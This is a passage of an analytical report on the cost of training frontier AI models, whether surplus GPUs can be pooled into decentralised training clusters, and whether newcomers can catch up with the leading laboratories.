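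*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, criticises the habit of reducing training to a single dollar figure and names DeepSeek-V3 as an example. It instead reports the elapsed training time for its 32-billion-parameter model, though it also gives a price of $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. For one stage of post-training, the team tried four learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model. Each trial used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so the four took about 37,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 9,000 for a single attempt. The team then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and checking the results. A later stage should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

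These sums are small compared with the cost of pretraining. But the team was applying a training recipe it already had, and the timeline excludes substantial new research. Developing the recipe accounts for most of the spending that a final-run figure omits.

### The final run as a share of development compute

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

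Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of leaked documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, for a total of $5 billion. Without that adjustment, the total would be $4 billion, and the final runs' share would rise from about 10% to 12%.

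The cost of OpenAI's final runs is less certain than the total. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Combining the lowest values gives about $130 million, and combining the highest gives almost $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely. For GPT-4o and other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. Even the $5 billion was partly a forecast, because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

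MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on development compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each total with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models that the company released. They counted releases from a period that started and ended one quarter later than the spending period, to allow for the delay between training and release. They estimated the cost of the runs with the formula above, using a range of utilisations and rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

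MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, which Denain and Wu consider too low because MiniMax's total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, since its published spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not the hardware it owns.

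These are also shares of spending, not of operations. A final run keeps the chips busy, but between experiments they often sit idle while engineers fix a fault or decide what to try next. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending. With only three companies and such wide ranges, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the estimates would have to be far off for final runs to account for most of the spending at any of the three.

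### What a whole programme would cost

Dividing the price of a Grok 4-sized run by these shares gives a rough cost for a development programme that ends in such a run:

| Price per H100-hour | Final run only | Programme at MiniMax's share | Programme at Z.ai's share | Programme at OpenAI's share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.50 | $123 million | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $1.70 | $418 million | $1.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
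| $2.35 | $578 million | $2.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $6.0 billion |
| $4.50 | $1.1 billion | $4.9 billion | $9.0 billion | $11.5 billion |

At a rent of $1.70 an hour, an organisation with $500 million could pay for the final run but not for the programme at any of these shares. At $0.50, it could almost pay for the cheapest version of the programme.

These totals may be too high for a single model, because the shares include all of the companies' research, some of it for later products or for none. Cottier and colleagues counted only the compute used to develop a particular model, and put it at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, or about $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion at $1.70 an hour. But their evidence comes mainly from GPT-3, two 2022 models (OPT-175B and BLOOM), and general data about Meta's infrastructure.

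A newcomer might also need fewer experiments than a leader, because it can copy methods that others have shown to work. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier would then be expected to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does seem to, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu's data doesn't show how much a newcomer saves by copying.

The leaders' current programmes are larger than most of those in the table. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with Denain and Wu's, because Anthropic doesn't say how much went on final runs, and internal use includes employees using Claude for ordinary work. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is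 increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

### Staff

These totals exclude the cost of the people who design the model. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that researchers, engineers and their managers accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost. Without the shares employees receive as part of their pay, the figure was roughly a fifth to a third. Cottier and colleagues had to guess from lists of contributors how much time each person had spent on the model, so the estimates are rough. They consider the 49% for Gemini Ultra unusually high, partly because Google's own chips made its hardware cheap.

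More recent accounts suggest that staff remain a large expense. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on development compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff made up 25% of the combined amount at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The comparison with the older sample is rough, since a company's payroll also includes people who don't develop models.

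Salaries don't fall when chips get cheaper. The $1.9 billion programme in the table rents compute at $1.70 an hour. If staff made up 29% of the full cost, they would add about $760 million, for a total of $2.6 billion. If rents then dropped to $0.50 an hour, compute would cost about $540 million, but staff would still cost $760 million. The total would be $1.3 billion, so a 71% fall in rents would cut the programme's cost by only half.

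## Testing whether surplus chips can be joined into a training cluster

A developer that can pay for Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours still needs about 100,000 chips, or about 12,500 eight-chip servers, working together to finish the run in 100 days. The lots publicly offered for rent are far smaller. SMM reported in September 2026 that a Chinese technology company wanted 16 H200 servers to train a 300-billion-parameter model. Another SMM report that month listed an offer of four H100 servers, with nine more awaiting confirmation, and a customer who wanted 16 for three months. The largest lot on offer was 158 servers with Chinese-made 910C chips. Even small lots were hard to find. Another customer offered 100,000 yuan per server per month for a three-month lease and got nothing.

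The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the 128 chips in 16 servers would take about 220 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The buyer therefore probably planned to continue training an existing model.

Laboratories mostly book the larger blocks of servers on long contracts. A newcomer that depended on 16-server lots would need almost 800 lots. Whether it could use them all for one training run depends on how much data the chips have to exchange.

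### How developers split a model and its data

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone, because the chips also store each parameter's gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment it needs) and a record of earlier adjustments.

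Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways to divide training among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within each layer and combine their partial results before starting the next. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Gradients later pass back through the groups in reverse order. In data parallelism, the developer runs several complete copies of the model on different parts of the data. At the end of every step, the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same change.

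Large runs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s using all three, plus a fourth that divides long texts between chips. Developers choose how to split the work based on the speed of the links between chips. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, but the network between servers is nearly ten times slower. Tensor parallelism needs the most communication, so it usually stays within a server. DeepSeek avoided it for V3 partly because of the H800's slower links.

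Chips may have to exchange data many times within a single training step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second. Every copy of the model must wait for the slowest one to finish a step before starting the next, so one poor connection can delay the whole cluster.

### How long one exchange takes

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model like V3, whose gradients come to about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits per parameter. The usual method of averaging gradients sends roughly twice that amount over each model copy's connection with each update, and V3's training required about 235,000 updates. The table extends Epoch AI's calculation to two faster connections.

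| Connection for each copy of the model | One exchange | All 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 servers with eight 400-gigabit network cards each | 0.8 seconds | 2.3 days |
| Business internet, 10 gigabits a second | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| Home upload, 60 megabits a second | 8 days | about 5,000 years |

The servers in the first row have the network cards that SMM's Chinese buyer specified. The times are for every link running at full speed with no delay from distance, so real exchanges would take longer.

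DeepSeek spent about 54 days pretraining V3 on 2,048 chips, or about 20 seconds per update. Adding 0.8 seconds to each update would make little difference, and engineers can avoid much of that delay by sending data while the chips compute. Over the business internet connection, however, the chips would wait 72 minutes after every 20 seconds of work. They would be idle more than 99% of the time, so even a 90% discount on the rent wouldn't make up for the slow network.

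### Failures in large clusters

Chips also fail during a run, and failures are more frequent in larger clusters. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That is about one interruption per chip every six years. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour.

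Data centres cope with failures by saving the model frequently, keeping spare servers ready and restarting automatically. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) modelled how much time remains for useful work if each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as in Meta's run. With 150,000 chips in one synchronised group, the modelled cluster did useful work 72% of the time, or 88% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into eight groups, each able to keep training if another stopped, raised this to 98%. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 18%, 40% and 80%.

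At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have only about as many failures as a cluster of 17,000 chips in this model. Hardware faults alone therefore shouldn't stop a competent newcomer.

Owners can also take back rented or borrowed chips. Avraham and colleagues ran a public project in which volunteers trained a model on their own hardware. The project had 330 contributing machines and 607 departures in 40 days, or roughly one every 95 minutes. That is about twice the rate of interruptions in Meta's run, although Meta had about 50 times as many chips. A conventional training program would have to restart from its last saved copy after each departure.

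### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, greatly reduces how much sites need to communicate during training. Each site starts with the same complete copy of the model and trains it separately on different data. After a set number of steps, each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. A coordinator averages these differences, treats the average as one large gradient and uses it to update the shared model. The update also includes momentum, so it partly continues in the direction of earlier updates. The sites then resume training from the updated model.

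In the original experiments, training could run for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the V3 example, 500 steps of 20 seconds take about two hours and 46 minutes. An exchange over the 10-gigabit connection takes 72 minutes, but sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts that to nine minutes, which would keep the chips busy about 95% of the time.

Later versions reduce the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the version that Douillard and colleagues tested, a coordinating program combines the updates that have arrived instead of waiting for every site. A site that has fallen behind can rejoin later.

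Each site still needs a fast internal network because it has to hold the whole model and train it in the ordinary way. DiLoCo could replace one cluster of 100,000 chips with ten clusters of 10,000, but not with 100,000 separate chips.

Splitting training across more sites can also produce a worse model for the same compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model, and 800 lots of 16 servers would need about 3.7 times as much.

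Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss in performance with eight groups. Their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for conventional training, with similar results for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also report that the method does better relative to conventional training as models grow, so the penalty Epoch AI cites may be too high for large models. But the 5-billion-parameter run used only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, which makes the results weak evidence about a frontier-scale run.

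### Linking several sites under one owner

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, whereas decentralised training relies on a community that pools its chips with no central body in charge. Both can use DiLoCo, but the groups that use them have very different resources.

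Leading laboratories already do distributed training. Kryś and colleagues say GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained in more than one data centre, though the distances are not public. Of the known examples with an Epoch AI compute estimate, GPT-4.5 used the most, at about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or an eighth of Grok 4's compute. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's parameter count. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* adds that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

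An owner who can afford dedicated fibre between sites doesn't need DiLoCo. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, totalling 10 gigawatts of power and linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Exchanging gradients between the sites at every step of a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run would add at most five days to 100 days of training. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because several sites mean more permits, more engineering work and more connections that can fail.

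A newcomer renting chips from several providers is unlikely to lay its own fibre between their sites, so it would depend more on training methods that need little communication between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can provide. A 400-billion-parameter model would need roughly 70 to 170 gigabits a second to exchange updates as often and with the same compression. Exchanging updates less often would reduce the bandwidth needed, but might also reduce the model's quality.

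Google has also tested training with temporarily idle chips. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and added up to 12 more groups when simulated spare capacity became available. With all 12, training took 62% of the original time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 50%, and test scores barely changed. Conventional training still took 80% of the original time, and adding only one or two groups made it slower because of the time needed to bring them in and synchronise them.

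This is close to what a newcomer would want to do with surplus compute, but Google owns both the chips and the software that coordinates them. A newcomer renting from several companies would have to negotiate access and install compatible software at each one, and any of them could withdraw.

### Pooling chips over the internet

Public training runs over the internet have been much smaller than those of the leading laboratories. The FLOP figures below come from the usual rule of thumb.

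| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware | Grok 4's compute is larger by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | about 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 160 B200s | about 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | about 19,000 times |
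| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | about 760,000 times |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its model as the product of the largest training run of this kind, by both parameters and compute. 0G Labs (2026) disputed this because it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of a run's size without the number of tokens. For example, Macrocosmos stopped training Orion-100B after two days to save money. The system processed about 9,000 tokens a second on average (Cruz, *Orion-100B*), and at that speed it would have needed almost four years to get through Covenant-72B's training data.

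Covenant-72B had the strongest results of the four. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, and up to 20 participants contributed to each update. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates that had been compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore busy about 94.5% of the time, even with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

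The participants used more expensive hardware than a hobbyist's spare gaming computer. Cruz estimates that eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent. The organisers had to extend the training schedule because fewer people took part than expected, so a developer relying on other people's spare chips can't be sure when a run will finish.

Avraham and colleagues trained the volunteer model Pluralis-8B with pipeline parallelism, so no machine had to hold the whole model. The software compressed the data passing between groups of layers about a hundredfold. Per unit of computing power, the system trained 63% as fast as a conventional H100 cluster. Scattered chips would therefore have to be at least 37% cheaper per unit of computing power to match the cluster's cost, before counting any loss in quality.

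Orion-100B is the closest of these to what a newcomer might do in a glut. Macrocosmos coordinated the run itself, without volunteers, on single A100s rented from several providers in five American data centres. Cruz reports that this setup ran at about 65% of the speed of a conventional cluster and argues that the cheaper hardware makes up for the lost speed. The company has yet to show this for a complete training run or with chips that the owner can take back at short notice.

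### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. One year of 20-fold growth from Covenant-72B would lead to a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The later Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B runs both used less compute than Covenant-72B.

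Epoch AI considers a much larger run technically feasible but doubts that decentralised projects will get enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It uses Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on people's computers, as one guide to how much computing power volunteers might provide. At its peak, the project had enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. This figure assumes that training would use the machines as efficiently as protein simulation did. Kryś and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because training and protein simulation make very different demands on hardware.

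Paying people to contribute chips might attract more chips than relying on volunteers. Bitcoin pays people directly for running their machines, and Epoch AI values the equipment behind it at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. A decentralised AI project would need a comparable source of income, particularly if it planned to give its model away.

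### Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better than pretraining does. A group of chips with a recent copy of the model can generate attempts at a task without communicating with other groups. It then sends the text of its attempts, which is tiny compared with a full set of gradients, to a central cluster. The cluster uses the scored attempts to update the model and distributes the new version. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generating chips can keep working with a model two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new version.

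The start-up Prime Intellect tested whether scattered chips could train a model together by using reinforcement learning to develop INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, from an existing one. More than 800 machines took part, and Epoch AI reports that the chips generating attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those updating the model. If half of a Grok 4-sized run were used for reinforcement learning with the same ratio, about 40% of the run's chip-hours could be on scattered hardware. The remaining 148 million chip-hours would still require about 60,000 H100s in well-connected clusters for 100 days.

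Small lots of chips would be useful for this work. A server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model the size of V3 at 8-bit precision. Sending the server a new copy of the model over a 10-gigabit connection takes about nine minutes. A newcomer could therefore skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, then rent one modest cluster for the updates and use scattered servers to generate attempts.

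The quality of the resulting models is less certain. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 appeared to perform worse in later tests than the model it started from. They don't know whether decentralised training was the cause, since other models trained with reinforcement learning had similar problems. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

### What to check before counting chips as a cluster

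Someone assessing an offer of surplus chips should ask about five things:

- Size of the largest block. Dividing the GPU-hours a run needs by the number of chips on one fast network gives its length. The 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was offering could finish a Grok 4-sized run in about 205 days, if they can all work together.
- Network. The seller should state the speed between servers and confirm that it applies across the whole block. If the chips are at several sites, the speed between sites determines how often they can exchange updates.
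- Chip generation. In a conventional run, the slowest chips set the pace. Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of Google's chips without a clear loss of quality, but the model had only 2 billion parameters and the slowest group was naturally just 18% behind the fastest.
- Power. Epoch AI's energy estimate for Grok 4 implies an average of about 125 megawatts for 100 days. Anyone buying chips without a building needs a site that already has this much power, because new American grid connections of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process.
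- Length of lease. A three-month lease is too short for a 100-day run, even if nothing goes wrong. The developer also needs time for experiments beforehand and a guarantee that the owner won't take the chips back halfway through.

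## Working out whether newcomers catch up or the frontier moves away

A newcomer that found 50,000 chips on one fast network, with enough power and a long enough lease, could train a model it couldn't have afforded a year earlier. But the leading laboratories could rent cheap chips too. Whether the newcomer would get closer to them depends mainly on how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls and how fast the leaders raise their spending.

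### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance, such as a score on test data. If *i* is the investment in dollars and *p* the performance, then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

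Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment achieves more, so the actors already in front can also get better models for the same money. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, far more people could afford that classifier, but anyone with $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

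Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. In their example, a capability appears once a model's performance passes a certain level, which none of the three can reach at first. The large investor reaches it after one round of improvements, the company after two and the individual after three. By then, the large investor is well past that level and may have found further capabilities. Each capability spreads, but the large investor keeps reaching new ones first. A drop in chip prices would speed up this sequence without changing its order.

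The example assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from improvements, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and they keep some of their best methods secret. Some also design their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google's own TPU chips gave it more AI computing power than anyone else in April 2026. Using them also makes its costs less dependent on the price of Nvidia's chips. These differences all favour the leaders, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters gives everyone else a model that most of them could never have afforded to train.

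### If returns to scale level off

The leaders' advantage would shrink if extra performance stopped being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which was already over 99% accurate in the early 2000s. Spending more on it gains almost nothing, so smaller developers can catch up. A leader may still keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. Pilz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most AI applications are far from any technical limit.

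Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when the gap would close. They compare a leader whose investment grows exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget, who gains only from better chips and methods. Each year the leader's effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor *b*, and the other developer's by a smaller factor *a*. If both start with *C* and performance is a function *P* of effective compute, the gap after *t* years is

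P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC).

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually shrinks to zero if *P* has an upper limit, because both developers approach that limit. If *P* has no upper limit and its curve meets some conditions on its shape, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few useful measures grow that slowly.

The answer can therefore depend on how someone measures the same ability. Under a common scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose a leader has 90 times a newcomer's effective compute, and the leader's model fails at 1% of the steps in a task while the newcomer's fails at 2%. After years of progress, those rates might fall to 0.01% and 0.02%. Someone asking single questions would no longer notice the difference, but the leader's model could still get through twice as many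 steps before a mistake became likely. In a contest where only the best model wins, such as a bid for a government contract, even a tiny lead could be decisive.

These results concern the long run. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a gap that eventually closes can widen first and may take a long time to close.

### How fast frontier costs grow

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They used 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, report growth equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year for the largest models.

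Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. This fits its other trends. Training compute has grown fivefold a year and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, which implies that costs grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

The cost of the most expensive known training runs has grown more slowly recently. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to track the most expensive run to date, and finds that its cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. The true growth may be faster, because there are no reliable estimates for the leading 2026 models.

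### How fast the cost of catching up falls

Estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance, vary much more. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

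*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure from prices. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. To exclude the part of the fall that came from providers cutting their profit margins, they repeated the calculation with only open-weight models, which anyone can run and which should therefore sell for close to cost. After they divided out the falling price of hardware, the cost still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. However, this is the cost of running a model. Training costs may have fallen at a different rate, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training.

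*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given capability is falling. It combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, it uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and data but differ in size. On average, the score rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among leading models, it also rose by 0.297 a year for reasons other than compute. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

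The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently and, counting gains from post-training, estimates catch-up algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the cost of achieving a benchmark score could plausibly fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but considered that range too high for catch-up algorithmic progress.

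Newcomers may catch up faster than the frontier advances. Erdil and colleagues, who built the economic model *GATE* (2025), suggest that algorithmic progress may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it requires a stronger model that someone has already trained.

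None of these estimates is firm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change them by almost a factor of ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

Small developers may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations. Their results, combined with estimates from other research, explained less than a 100-fold gain in compute efficiency at small scale, while earlier work had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they reconstructed at large scale came from innovations that save more as compute grows. For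 example, switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformers behind today's language models reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found little sign that the gains from these innovations depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' own models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. If those figures are right, universities and hobbyists would lose the most. A newcomer with $50 million for a training run would be working at a scale where most of these innovations already help.

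### What a halving of chip prices is worth

If chip prices halved overnight and the leaders kept to the run sizes they had already planned, a frontier run would cost half as much. If frontier costs then grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would return to their old level in nine and a half months. At a factor of 3.5 a year, they would return in less than seven. A newcomer that couldn't quite afford a frontier run before the price drop would have that long to start one. But if the leaders spent their savings on larger runs, the newcomer would gain no ground, because everyone's money would buy twice as much compute.

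For a fixed capability, the gains from cheaper hardware and better methods multiply. If hardware improves about 1.3 times a year and algorithms improve 3 to 6 times, the total cost falls by a factor of about 4 to 8 a year. Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 raises that to 4.5 to 9. If the cost falls by a factor of 4 a year, halving chip prices lets a given budget reach the capability six months sooner. If it falls by a factor of 8, halving chip prices saves four months. At MIRI's upper figure it would save only about two months, so a glut matters less if methods improve very quickly.

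Suppose a newcomer has $50 million for a final training run and wants to match Grok 4, which cost about $490 million to train in 2025. If the cost of doing so falls by a factor of 4 to 8 each year, the newcomer could afford it after 13 to 20 months, or after 9 to 14 months if chip prices halve at the start. But after 13 to 20 months, the leaders' largest run would cost between $1.3 billion and $3.9 billion. That is 26 to 78 times the newcomer's budget, compared with about 10 times for Grok 4.

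This calculation assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper, which wasn't true for many renters in 2026. If rents stayed flat, the newcomer would depend on better methods alone and need 15 to 25 months.

### Two kinds of glut

The table compares two kinds of glut. In the first, chip supply outgrows demand while investors keep funding the leaders. In the second, investment collapses and the leaders have to cut back. The calculations use 40% utilisation and a starting rent of $2.35 per H100-hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026. They treat the leaders' largest training run as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the compute used to train Grok 4.

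If investment continues, chip rents halve and the leaders' spending on their largest run still grows 3.5 times in a year, bringing that run to 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If investment collapses, rents fall to $0.50 and the leaders cut their spending on the run by about four-fifths. The run stays the same size because chips are almost five times cheaper to rent.

| Rent for the final run | Before the glut | Investment continues | Investment collapses | Comparable spending in 2025 |
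|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $5 million | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (0.6%) | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (0.2%) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (3%) | Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, $2.75 million |
| $50 million | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6%) | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2%) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (28%) | A year of final runs at MiniMax, about $32 million, or Z.ai, about $27 million |
| $500 million | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (61%) | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (17%) | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2.8 times) | Grok 4, $490 million |
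| $5 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (6 times) | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP (1.7 times) | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP (28 times) | No known run |

The figures in brackets compare each run with the leaders' largest run in the same case. The first column shows only the rent for the final run. Final runs took 10% to 23% of development compute spending at the three companies for which estimates exist, so an organisation with $500 million for all its compute would be at the $50 million row or somewhat above it.

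Some of the largest runs could not be finished in a reasonable time. Spending $5 billion at $0.50 per H100-hour would use about 4.2 million H100s for 100 days, but Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

If investment continues, the newcomer with $50 million can train a model with about three times the compute used for GPT-4, twice what it could afford before. But its training run falls from 6% to 2% of the size of the leaders' run. The leaders would probably buy the cheap chips, since Anthropic was already buying expensive short-term compute in 2026.

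A glut might even let the leaders keep scaling up for longer. In Epoch AI's trends, the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training compute. The largest training runs therefore take a growing share of the supply, which can't continue forever, and extra chips would postpone that limit.

The newcomer does much better if investment collapses. Its $50 million run is then 28% the size of the leaders' run, and $500 million is enough to overtake them. Fogelson and colleagues explain that such a collapse could happen if revenue doesn't grow fast enough to pay for continued exponential growth in training compute, in which case the gap in compute may itself narrow. They also show that slower growth in compute can delay convergence, so a newcomer might gain on weakened leaders while progress slows for everyone.

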